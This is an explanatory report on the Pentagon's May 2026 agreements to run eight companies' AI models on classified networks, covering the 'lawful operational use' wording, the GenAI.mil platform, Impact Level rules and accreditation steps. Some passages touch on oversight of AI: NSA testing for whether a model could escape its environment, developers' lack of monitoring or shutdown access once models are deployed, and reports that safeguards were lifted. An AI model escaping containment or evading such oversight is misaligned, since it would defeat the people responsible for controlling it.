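# The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with AI companies for classified networks

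## What the Pentagon announced on May 1, 2026

On May 1, 2026, the US Department of Defense announced agreements with American technology companies to run their artificial intelligence on its classified networks, the closed computer systems the military uses for secret and top-secret information. By the end of the day, the list included eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It did not include Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had reached those networks before any of its rivals, but was now suing the department after a dispute over limits on military use.

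The U.S. Department of War announced the agreements in a five-paragraph press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The name "Department of War" comes from an executive order by President Trump, and an official change would take an act of Congress, as Vincent noted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Most of the contract text is secret, so the release's exact wording has drawn more attention than usual.

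### The prototype awards of July 2025

Before these agreements, on July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contract awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All four build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million. The office published only these spending limits, not the amounts the department paid.

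The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning work processes built around agents. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

The contracts themselves became public a year later through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from warfighting and intelligence to logistics. They had also agreed to exchange information with the department, which could brief them on missions, threats and its plans for AI. The companies would advise it on strategy, report on their models' performance, join tabletop exercises and forecast the risks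 of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this last task is a conflict of interest because the companies would be assessing the dangers of their own products. Later versions of the contracts added deliverables whose descriptions the government redacted.

Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (February 19, 2026) that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir. The other three suppliers' models, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, ran on unclassified systems. Anthropic then refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and the department quickly made classified-network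 deals with the other three.

As of May 1, intelligence analysts still depended on Claude, and the move to ChatGPT and Gemini had run into technical problems, according to a New York Times report published in the Miami Herald as *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*.

### The release, claim by claim

The department called all eight suppliers "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies", though they are of three rather different kinds. Some of the deals were not new, and Redmondmag's *Pentagon Expands AI Deals With Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Others* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account of which ones added to earlier agreements.

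| Company | What it chiefly brings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Grok, a frontier model | Earlier |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, a frontier model | Earlier |
| Google | Gemini, a frontier model | Earlier |
| NVIDIA | Open-weight models | New |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | New |
| Microsoft | Cloud infrastructure | New |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud infrastructure | New |
| Oracle | Cloud infrastructure | New, added the same day |

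SpaceX is on the list because it "now includes xAI", according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office. NVIDIA is best known for its chips, and it backs Reflection, a startup. The developer of an open-weight model gives users its trained parameters, so they can run and alter the model without the developer. Pentagon officials usually call such models "open source".

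OpenAI confirmed that its part of the announcement was the agreement it had made public around the start of March, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. Amazon and Microsoft had worked in classified environments for years, and AP could not establish whether the new agreements changed much for them. The New York Times judged the cloud deals less significant than the earlier ones with OpenAI and Google, reasoning that cloud companies host models, while agreements with the model makers determine how the Pentagon uses the models.

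**The networks.** The companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" on Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, the department's labels for cloud systems that hold secret data and the most highly classified data. The future tense leaves open whether the companies already had approval. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) took the release to mean that all eight companies' systems were now approved for those networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* said it was unclear whether every company already had full authorization or some were still working toward it. DefenseScoop's caution seems justified, given what a Pentagon spokesperson said about the state of the contracts (below).

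The companies' systems are to run on the networks "for lawful operational use". The release does not define the phrase or list any excluded uses. Anthropic had asked for such a list, so reporters treated the phrase as the most important part of the announcement.

The agreements are meant to support "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations", the three parts of the department's AI strategy. Enterprise operations are, roughly, the department's office work. The department describes the benefits only in general terms, as faster data synthesis, better understanding of a situation, and help for commanders and troops in making decisions. In a separate statement, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of "human-machine teams" but also named no specific task.

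Others made quite different guesses about how the military would use the AI. The New York Times suggested that it might list possible targets for air strikes and sift large volumes of intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who once worked on policy at the Pentagon, talked to DefenseScoop mostly about paperwork, such as briefing papers, rigid forms and correctly formatted talking points. The release is compatible with all of these uses and doesn't indicate how much of the work will be of either kind.

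The only usage figures are for GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, which 1.3 million people had used in five months. They may show that staff want such tools, but they are not evidence of how the tools perform with secret data or in combat.

The department promised "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier that is costly or slow to replace. Officials said avoiding this dependence was the main reason for signing so many companies at once.

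The release closes with a paragraph on American leadership in AI. The department wrote that this leadership depends on developers that allow "the full and effective use of their capabilities" for its missions. That phrase reads like a reference to Anthropic, although the company's name does not appear in the release.

### How seven companies became eight

The morning version of the announcement listed seven companies. MLex quoted it at 9:32 a.m. Washington time (13:32 GMT) in *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026), and the same text went out by e-mail as the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026). Some hours later, the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted on X that Oracle had "officially agreed to join the list".

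The department then revised the release on its website, changing "seven" to "eight" and adding Oracle to the two sentences that list the companies. The rest matches the e-mailed version word for word. News reports from that morning still give the number as seven, which is why both numbers are still in use.

Oracle issued its own release the same day, describing an agreement to deploy its AI capabilities "for lawful use", without the word "operational" (Oracle, 2026). The release repeated much of the department's language and included a statement from Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He praised Oracle for "secure, high-performance infrastructure" on which to run AI and did not mention any Oracle model.

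### Whether the official text has the word "any"

Both versions of the department's release, the e-mailed morning text and the revised text on the website, use the phrase "for lawful operational use", without "any" before "lawful". The early MLex report quotes the same phrase. Some reports give the standard as "any lawful operational use" or "any lawful use".

The extra word "any" seems to have two origins. BeInCrypto, in *US Department of War Signs AI Agreements With 7 Top Tech Companies*, wrote "any lawful operational use" without quotation marks, as its own paraphrase. The New York Times put the shorter phrase "any lawful use" in quotation marks and reported that, according to the department, the companies had agreed to this standard. It didn't attribute the phrase to the release, so the phrase may well come from an official or from the earlier quarrel with Anthropic.

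The paraphrase is close to how officials talk. Michael told an audience in Washington the following week that the companies had promised the Pentagon use of their tools "for all lawful use cases", according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). The department's spoken position has no exceptions, while its published sentence is a little vaguer. The companies are bound by their contracts, not by a press release, and the wording of those contracts need not be the same for all eight.

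### What the department did not announce

The release gives no prices or start dates. Breaking Defense noted that the department had not disclosed how much the companies would receive, "if anything". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* comes closest to giving a schedule. It reports that Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, expected additional models on GenAI.mil "within the next few months" and wanted to extend the platform to the secret and top-secret levels. He gave no date for any of the eight companies.

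It was also unclear what each company had signed. The release opens by saying that the department "has entered into agreements" with the companies, but a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already on contract and others were still finalizing the details. The spokesperson did not name the companies in either group. DefenseScoop asked for more information that day and got no answer. An "agreement" in the release could therefore mean anything from a signed contract, as in OpenAI's case, to a deal whose terms were still open.

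The department did not publish the contracts, and the press learned about their terms from anonymous sources. People briefed on the negotiations told the New York Times that at least some companies had obtained safeguards on drones and surveillance similar to those Anthropic had wanted. A person familiar with one company's agreement told AP that it called for human oversight of missions where AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. AP did not name the company. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither outlet printed the clauses. If the accounts are accurate, the phrase "lawful operational use" covers contracts that differ on the points the department and Anthropic disagreed about.

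The department also did not say whether the models on classified networks would refuse a range of dangerous requests, as developers train their commercial models to do. Axios had reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. In September, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described documents in which the military sought "minimal refusal rates". The department and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

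### Why the department wanted several suppliers

Michael explained the reasoning on CNBC the same morning. "It's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," he said, adding that the one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted". The department had therefore sought a mix of open-source developers, proprietary model makers and infrastructure companies. *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic's Mythos A 'National Security Moment'* (Jain, 2026) reports that he also said xAI's and OpenAI's models were already deployed and that the department would use each model for what it did best.

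Those remarks contain two complaints. The first is that a sole provider may fail or fall behind its competitors. Michael made this point most clearly in September, when he asked what would have happened if the Pentagon's only model had been one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". Adding suppliers helps with this problem. The second complaint is that a sole provider can insist on conditions. Adding suppliers helps with that only if they accept the terms the first one turned down, so the number of companies on the list matters less than what each of them signed.

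The department had also had four frontier developers under contract since July 2025, but only one had a model that already worked on classified systems. Michael more or less conceded this a week after the announcement, when he described the Pentagon as having been "single-threaded on one vendor". He said he could not simply turn on a few other models because classified systems take a lot of work to integrate with. The companies on the new list faced the same difficulty, and the change took months. By September 10, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, Michael told reporters (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

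Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president who works with government customers, thought the department's aim was sensible. He told Nextgov/FCW that models overtake one another within months, and that the best one for writing code may not be the best for managing supplies or for targeting. He expected the Pentagon to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". Waldron had a commercial interest in that outcome because Oracle sells infrastructure that can run any of them, but his reasoning is sound regardless.

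Kahn, who had no such stake, also welcomed the announcement, calling it "necessary and, frankly, inevitable" and "long overdue". She thought Pentagon staff should have the same choice of tools on classified systems that civilians have in daily life. She also approved of putting the word "lawful" up front to address public anxiety.

Kahn cautioned that to have any real effect at scale, the Pentagon must train users against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and teach them where these systems go wrong. The release doesn't mention training. She thought having several models would help, because people who can compare their answers soon learn that the systems differ in accuracy and speed. That is plausible for a form or a short summary, which the user can check, but less so for a digest of thousands of intercepted messages. Nobody has time to reread all the messages,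 and two models that agree may both have missed the same thing.

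## The department's AI strategy and GenAI.mil

The May agreements carry out orders that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed sixteen weeks earlier. On January 9, 2026, he addressed a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, to the Pentagon's senior leaders and commanders. The Department of War (2026) released it on January 12, the day Hegseth gave a speech on the subject. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), counted it as one of three coordinated memos.

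### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth wanted the whole military, from combat units to back offices, to become an "AI-first" force. Staff were to rebuild procedures as they would have designed them if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to existing work.

He named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader. Each project's future users were to give a first demonstration within six months, and the leaders were to show their progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Three of the projects are about fighting. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network builds agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two projects are about intelligence. Open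 Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant's one-line description (deterrence through "dynamic pressure with interpretable results") is hard to understand. The last two, Enterprise Agents and GenAI.mil, are for office work.

The strategy's entry on GenAI.mil comes closest to an order for the May agreements. Hegseth wanted all three million civilian and military personnel to have access to America's leading models "at all classification levels". Claude was then the only frontier model on classified networks, so the department needed deals with other companies to give staff there a choice.

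Hegseth's memo set short deadlines. He told the CDAO to arrange with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and he made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The military's branches had 30 days to hand over catalogs of their data. Any office that refused a CDAO request for data had to justify the refusal within seven days. He wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its developers and users intend, but Hegseth didn't define the word and may have meant only agreement among offices.

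He also told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not required by an act of Congress. The memo lists no exceptions, so on its face this power extends to DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

### The "any lawful use" instruction

Near the end of the strategy, in a section on "Hard-Nosed Realism" about responsible AI, Hegseth required models to be free of ideological "tuning" and of "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He then directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to "incorporate standard 'any lawful use' language into any DoW contract" for AI services "within 180 days". The deadline was July 8, 2026, almost ten weeks after the May announcement.

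Hegseth gave the task to the acquisition side of the Pentagon, although Defense One (2026) reported that it fell to the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael, who holds that post, became the department's public voice in the dispute with Anthropic.

The order covers every contract for AI services. Hegseth did not define "lawful", say who decides what is lawful, or list forbidden uses. His order binds the department's officials, but a company takes on the obligation only by signing, so Anthropic could refuse. In February, Michael described the same aim for all four companies then under contract. "We have to be able to use any model for all lawful use cases," he said, adding that the Pentagon's own safeguards must override a company's (Defense One, 2026).

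Some reporters used the phrase "any lawful use" about the May agreements, and it dates back at least to this memo. The department wrote "lawful operational use" in its announcement and has not explained the change.

### Senator Warner's objection

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and five other Democratic senators criticized the strategy on March 25 in letters to AI and cloud companies, which Senator Warner's office (2026) published. They accepted rapid adoption of commercial AI as "a legitimate objective" but called the strategy "conspicuously silent" on governance, roughly the rules for who may use a system, for what purpose, and who is responsible for the result. They wrote that earlier federal guidance, including the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had treated governance as central. They also saw a "clear disregard" for legal oversight and meaningful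 testing. In a separate statement on the pressure on Anthropic, Senator Warner's office accused the department of seeking to "completely ignore AI governance".

The memo's text supports most of this. The word "governance" does not appear in it, and testing appears only once, in the list of areas where Hegseth wanted staff to "eliminate blockers". That list puts "test and evaluation and certification" between approvals to operate software and contracting. This could be read as an order to test faster or to test less, and Hegseth set no minimum amount of testing that would settle the question.

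The department also has AI guidance outside the memo. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD 2024* lists software for testing AI systems and a set of "Guidelines and Guardrails" for generative AI. Hegseth told the CDAO to bring such guidance into line with the memo rather than repealing it, and it is unclear how much of it survives. Even before the memo, in 2025, experts pointed out to DefenseScoop that the department had cut its office for operational testing, and they questioned whether the CDAO still had anyone working on responsible AI.

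The senators addressed their nine questions only to the companies, so the department's answer has to be inferred from what officials said elsewhere. In February, Michael argued that the law is the safeguard. "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply," he said, according to DefenseScoop. At a Senate hearing on April 30, Hegseth stressed the competition, saying "We absolutely have to stay ahead," according to Lee (2026) in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*.

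Michael's argument has some force, because voters elect Congress, not AI companies. But he also relied on regulations, and the board Hegseth told him to set up can waive requirements the department wrote for itself. A promise to follow the rules is less reassuring when the office making it can suspend some of them. In July, Senator Warren's office was still complaining that the department had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing and safeguards.

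### GenAI.mil, from one model to three

GenAI.mil was already running when Hegseth signed the memo. The department had opened it on December 9, 2025, with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025) states that every tool on the platform was certified for Impact Level 5 (IL5), the level for sensitive but unclassified data.

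The launch was abrupt: *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on staff computers. According to Joint Base San Antonio, some people doubted it was genuine until posters and an e-mail from Hegseth reassured them. In the e-mail, which Lopez quotes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in and start using the tool immediately, and that "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day."

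GenAI.mil is close to an ordinary commercial chatbot. Users can ask questions, upload files, have the model draw on those files or on a web search, and run longer "deep research" tasks, according to CDO Magazine (2026). They can also build agents, and the department had counted 100,000 of these by April. Michael gave the examples of writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the platform's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

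Adding other models took much longer than Hegseth had expected. The Department of War signed an agreement with xAI in December and announced it in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In his January 12 speech, excerpted by Air University, Hegseth said that Grok would go live "later this month". On February 9, the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* announced the plan to add ChatGPT. Neither model reached the platform until August 31. Vincent reported that officials had originally promised Claude as well, but that the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

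Security testing seems to explain at least part of the delay. In June, an OpenAI official still expected to deploy ChatGPT in "early July". A former defense official who had taken part in such tests described the "arduous" process to Nextgov. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, which involves finding computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, and compiling the data that the model will use. The National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get into the environment or that the model could get out of it.

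Hegseth's 30-day target applies to new releases of a model, and updates may go faster once a company has an approved environment. But the seven months of work on ChatGPT suggests that the department did not simply drop its security checks after the January memo, which is weak evidence against the senators' account. However, the checks the former official described cover intrusion and escape, and would not show how often a model misstates a regulation or gets a supply figure wrong.

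The two newcomers, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, do much the same work as Gemini. The Department of War release on ChatGPT Mil lists chat, files, projects and custom chatbots for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The release on Grok for Government adds a choice of three reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" for recurring tasks, with market research and supply chains as examples. A defense official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

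### What the user counts measure

The May announcement reported 1.3 million GenAI.mil users. Earlier, about 80,000 people had been using generative AI across the department, a number that Michael dated to December 2025 and Mazol to the beginning of Trump's second term. By February, all but one of the military services had made GenAI.mil their preferred platform, a Pentagon official told DefenseScoop. In June, the department moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto the platform and announced a new user total. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a later total, as do ExecutiveGov and officials at a September conference.

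| 2026 | Count | What officials counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 1.1 million | "unique users" | DefenseScoop |
| May 1 | 1.3 million | people who had used it | May announcement |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | people "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| Late June | 1.6 million | people who "have used" it | Department of War |
| Early July | 1.7 million | users | ExecutiveGov |
| August 31 | 1.7 million | "unique users" | Department of War |
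| September 22 | 1.7 million | people who "have used" it | Harper |
| September 24 | over 2 million | users in one week | Graham |

Most of these figures count people who have opened the platform at least once. More than half of a workforce of three million did so within nine months, which is good evidence of the platform's reach but poor evidence of how much work people do with it. CDO Magazine reported in May that 1.3 million users had entered more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 each since December, roughly two a week.

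Michael's claim for June does not fit that rate, because 1.5 million people asking one question a day would submit 57 million prompts in 38 days. He was probably describing everyone who had ever used the platform. Mazol's estimate of about half a million "power users", who seem to use generative AI nearly every day, is more believable and more informative than the totals.

The figure of two million in a week is harder to explain. Officials had been repeating 1.7 million since early July, so Mazol may have had an old number. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could also have brought in new users. Or the later figure may count something other than distinct people, such as log-ins.

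Not all of this use is voluntary. Hegseth told everyone to log in, and under his memo, decisions about future funding are to rest mainly on metrics of "usage and mission impact". An office that wants to keep its AI budget therefore has a reason to report many users. Officials have given examples of impact but no measurements. The June release credits users with cutting "many tasks from months to days" but names none of those tasks. Michael imagined an employee finishing the report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, but didn't mention how long it would take to check the draft.

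### What users say about it

DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported mixed early reactions. Some users praised the tool for memos and presentations, while others questioned its military value, according to the summary in Geo News' *GenAI.mil*. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that some officials had trouble fitting it into their work and that the lack of training worried people with little AI experience. Six months after the launch, Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was still a waitlist. That is about one in thirty of the users he claimed, a low share given Kahn's warning about automation bias.

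In September, officials with access to the platform spoke to Vincent on condition of anonymity. One enthusiastic official had issued an "edict" that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. The official admitted that the tool was "not perfect" but wanted people to learn how to use it. Orders like this increase the user count whether or not the AI improves the product.

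Another official warned against overselling the department's progress. This person pays for Claude at home and claimed to finish work there in 20 minutes that would take four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous official's estimate for unspecified tasks, and it compares Claude with government systems in general, so it is weak evidence that Claude is better than the models on GenAI.mil.

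The official said that GenAI.mil had no API access (a way for other programs to call the model), that they could not build agents, and that the model could not work inside an e-mail inbox. The complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the department's count of agents, unless the official meant agents that act in other programs. All three limits concern what a model can connect to. The official was speaking after ChatGPT and Grok had been added, so having more models to choose from had not removed those limits, at least for this official.

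More connections would also require more computing power, which the department is short of. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," Cameron Stanley said at the September conference that Harper covered. He wanted the department to reduce the cost of running models by choosing the right size for each job. The Pentagon has requested nearly $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them.

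## Impact Levels 6 and 7 and the cloud companies that host them

The May agreements concern networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, one and two levels above GenAI.mil. On these networks, a commercial model has no connection to the internet and usually none to the company that developed it. It must run in a data center that the government has approved for classified work. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle, three of the eight companies on the May list, already ran such data centers.

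### What each level may hold

The Impact Levels come from the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which authorizes commercial clouds for the department. The rules predate the current AI boom, as the first version of DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* dates from January 2015.

A cloud's level depends on how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if someone stole it, altered it or made it unavailable. The current guide has four levels.

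| Level | Data | Who may share the cloud | How department users connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public data and other unclassified data of low sensitivity | Anyone, including the public | Internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, including data that directly supports military operations | Mainly US government bodies and their contractors | Mostly NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network |
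| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | Mostly NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified data up to secret | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | SIPRNet, the department's secret network |

Controlled unclassified information is unclassified material that a law or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The official responsible for the data decides whether it needs IL5 rather than IL4, which is partly a matter of judgment. Secret data has to go to IL6.

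### How IL6 differs from IL5

DISA is unclear about how an IL5 cloud must be separated from other customers. In one passage it accepts logical separation, in which software keeps customers apart on shared machines, but in its list of IL5 requirements it demands physical separation from every customer outside the federal government. DISA notes that this second section is under review.

An IL6 cloud must run on dedicated hardware in a facility approved for classified work. The cloud and the systems that administrators use to manage it must form a closed environment, which users reach over private SIPRNet lines or other approved circuits. A model at IL6 therefore can't search the public web or send a prompt to its developer's own servers. An IL5 cloud also has private connections, but they lead to a network with gateways to the internet.

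DISA does not consider an IL6 cloud "commercially available", because only a provider with a federal contract may offer one. But it expects the infrastructure to be "an exact or close copy" of what the provider sells to other customers.

The staff rules are also stricter at IL6. At IL4 and IL5, DISA checks whether the people running the cloud are "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents. At IL6 they must all be U.S. citizens with a favorable background investigation and a clearance that matches the data, according to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, which describes an earlier version of the guide. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* mentions the same citizenship restriction.

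### Why IL7 is only semi-official

DISA's guide has no IL7. It covers information only up to secret, as does its companion for the offices that use the clouds, DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Both refer missions above secret to other policies. DISA notes that the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds for those missions. Microsoft says its top-secret cloud operates under Intelligence Community Directive 503, a separate set of rules.

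People in the field arrived at "Impact Level 7" by continuing the numbering. The department used the term in its May announcement, and Breaking Defense called it "semi-official". Not all the companies use it. Oracle lists the levels it supports as 2, 4, 5 and 6, then "Top Secret" and "Special Access Programs", according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026). Special Access Programs restrict access further than an ordinary clearance does.

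The loose label has caused at least one error. DW described both IL6 and IL7 as approved for information "up to the secret level", which is true only of IL6. The label also makes the department's announcement harder to check, because DISA's public guide lists requirements for IL6 clouds but not for IL7.

### How a commercial model gets onto a secret network

An AI company could build its own secret cloud to run its model, but it would struggle to get approval before it has a classified contract. DISA can't authorize an IL6 cloud until the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has cleared the building, and that agency can't start without a classified contract. Companies with earlier classified contracts already have cleared buildings, so the easiest option for a newcomer is to run its model in one of those.

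According to Fortune (2026), specialist firms also sell services that help government offices use commercial models on confidential data without exposing the data through training. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of these firms, Ask Sage, estimated the market at "probably" $2 billion, though he has an obvious interest in a large estimate.

The developer then supplies a copy of the model's weights, its trained parameters, and someone installs them inside the closed environment. For Claude, a contractor did this on an "air-gapped" system, which has no connection to outside networks, according to AIChief's summary of a court declaration by Ramasamy, who set up Anthropic's national security team.

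Approval comes in two steps. First, an independent assessor tests the product, and at IL6 both DISA and the counterintelligence agency check the assessor's report. If they accept it, a DISA official grants a "provisional authorization". The authorization covers one product at one level, so a company can have one product approved and another not. A model service in another company's cloud benefits from the host's security measures but still needs its own assessment. Second, the office that wants to use the product must accept the risk to its own data by issuing an "authority to operate".

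Next, the department has to connect the model to its data and users. DISA wants only the department to hold the encryption keys for stored data, so that the cloud company's staff can't easily read it. The rest of this work depends on the software around the model. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining people who rely on the old one takes much longer. Emil Michael had described integration as slow. Both accounts can be true if the swap takes minutes only when the replacement is already approved and connected, and Michael was talking about the work of getting it to that point.

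Some of this work must be repeated for each new version of the model. DISA requires continuous monitoring of an authorized cloud and has a formal process for changes to it. Ramasamy stated that Anthropic could not push an update into the closed system because the Pentagon had to approve and install any change. Meeting Hegseth's 30-day target for new models depends on how quickly officials can approve and install them.

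### What the developer can no longer see

On its ordinary service, a developer runs the model on servers it controls, so it can look for patterns of misuse, suspend an account or tighten a filter the same day. These measures and the model's training make up the developer's safety stack, the layers that block or detect certain uses.

Most of that does not extend into a closed network. In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that after deployment it had no visibility into the Pentagon's use of Claude, no technical means of controlling the model and no "kill switch", according to Axios in *Anthropic* (2026). It added that the Pentagon could test a model before deploying it. Anthropic had a strong reason to argue this, since the government was calling it a security risk partly on the theory that the company could interfere with Claude.

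The government later stopped defending that theory. The *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), from a federal court in California, records that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access once the department deploys its technology in a national security system. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The technical point now has much stronger support than Anthropic's word alone.

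A model trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them on a secret network, because the effects of that training are stored in its weights. Filters can also run there if the department agrees to install them. But the developer would not learn which requests were refused or which got through, so it would have no routine way to find out whether anyone had crossed its red lines, the uses it says it will not allow.

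The cloud company sees somewhat more, though probably not the requests staff make to a model. DISA lets a provider keep records of how customers use and manage the service, for purposes such as billing, planning capacity and spotting malicious activity. It bars the provider from "data mining" the department's e-mail, files or communications for any purpose outside the contract. A provider might therefore notice that one office used a lot of computing power one night, but it has no general right to find out why. Unless a contract gives someone else a role, only the department can routinely read what its staff ask a model to do.

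This arrangement makes sense because a developer that could read secret prompts would itself be a security problem. But it also means that outside supervision has to be negotiated separately for each contract. OpenAI tried to keep some supervision by insisting on cloud-only deployment, while an open-weight model can run without its developer's involvement.

### The claim that onboarding now takes under three months

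Reuters reported in *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) that bringing a company onto the secret and top-secret levels used to take 18 months or longer and now takes less than three months. Reuters attributed the new figure to "newer AI entrants" without naming them, and gave no source for the old one. The Pentagon's announcement contains neither number.

Reuters reported that the process became faster after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which it dated to March, only about two months before the report appeared. A company that started after the break could barely have finished by then, so the entrants may have been repeating a promised schedule or describing the end of work that had begun earlier.

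Waits varied in other cases. ChatGPT's wait of almost seven months to join GenAI.mil was for IL5 alone. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) reports that Microsoft got approval for OpenAI's models at IL4 and IL5 in September 2024 and at IL6 in early February 2025. The IL6 approval came about five months after the others and a year before Hegseth's strategy, so 18 months was not a universal wait even then. But the approval dates don't show when the work for either approval began, and Microsoft was adding a service to clouds that the government already trusted.

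This last point probably explains much of the difference between the figures. A model could plausibly move into an approved cloud in less than three months, but a company building a new cloud is unlikely to finish that quickly because it has to get its building cleared and its security assessed. If the company also wants to offer its own service for managing encryption keys, DISA sends that service to the National Security Agency for an evaluation that alone takes at least three months.

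The department could also have saved time by skipping steps. Its chief information officer can waive the rule that a cloud company needs provisional authorization before it wins a contract, and Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" can waive other internal requirements. Reuters did not report how the military sped up the process, so the three-month figure could reflect more assessors working in parallel, which would be good news, or fewer checks, which would be worrying.

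### Microsoft, AWS and Oracle

On the day of the announcement, Michael referred to "infrastructure companies like Microsoft and AWS". Besides providing infrastructure, a cloud company decides which models to offer in its classified data centers, and it may hold the contract under which the military uses them.

**Microsoft** had the most complete published record before May. It runs Azure Government Secret, which DISA has authorized at IL6, and a separate top-secret cloud. In January 2025, it announced that 26 more products had approval for the top-secret cloud, including Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models (Microsoft, 2025). Approval at the secret level followed a few weeks later. Phillips, a Microsoft vice president, said that customers could also run open-source models in these clouds, and named Palantir as an early user of Azure OpenAI in both.

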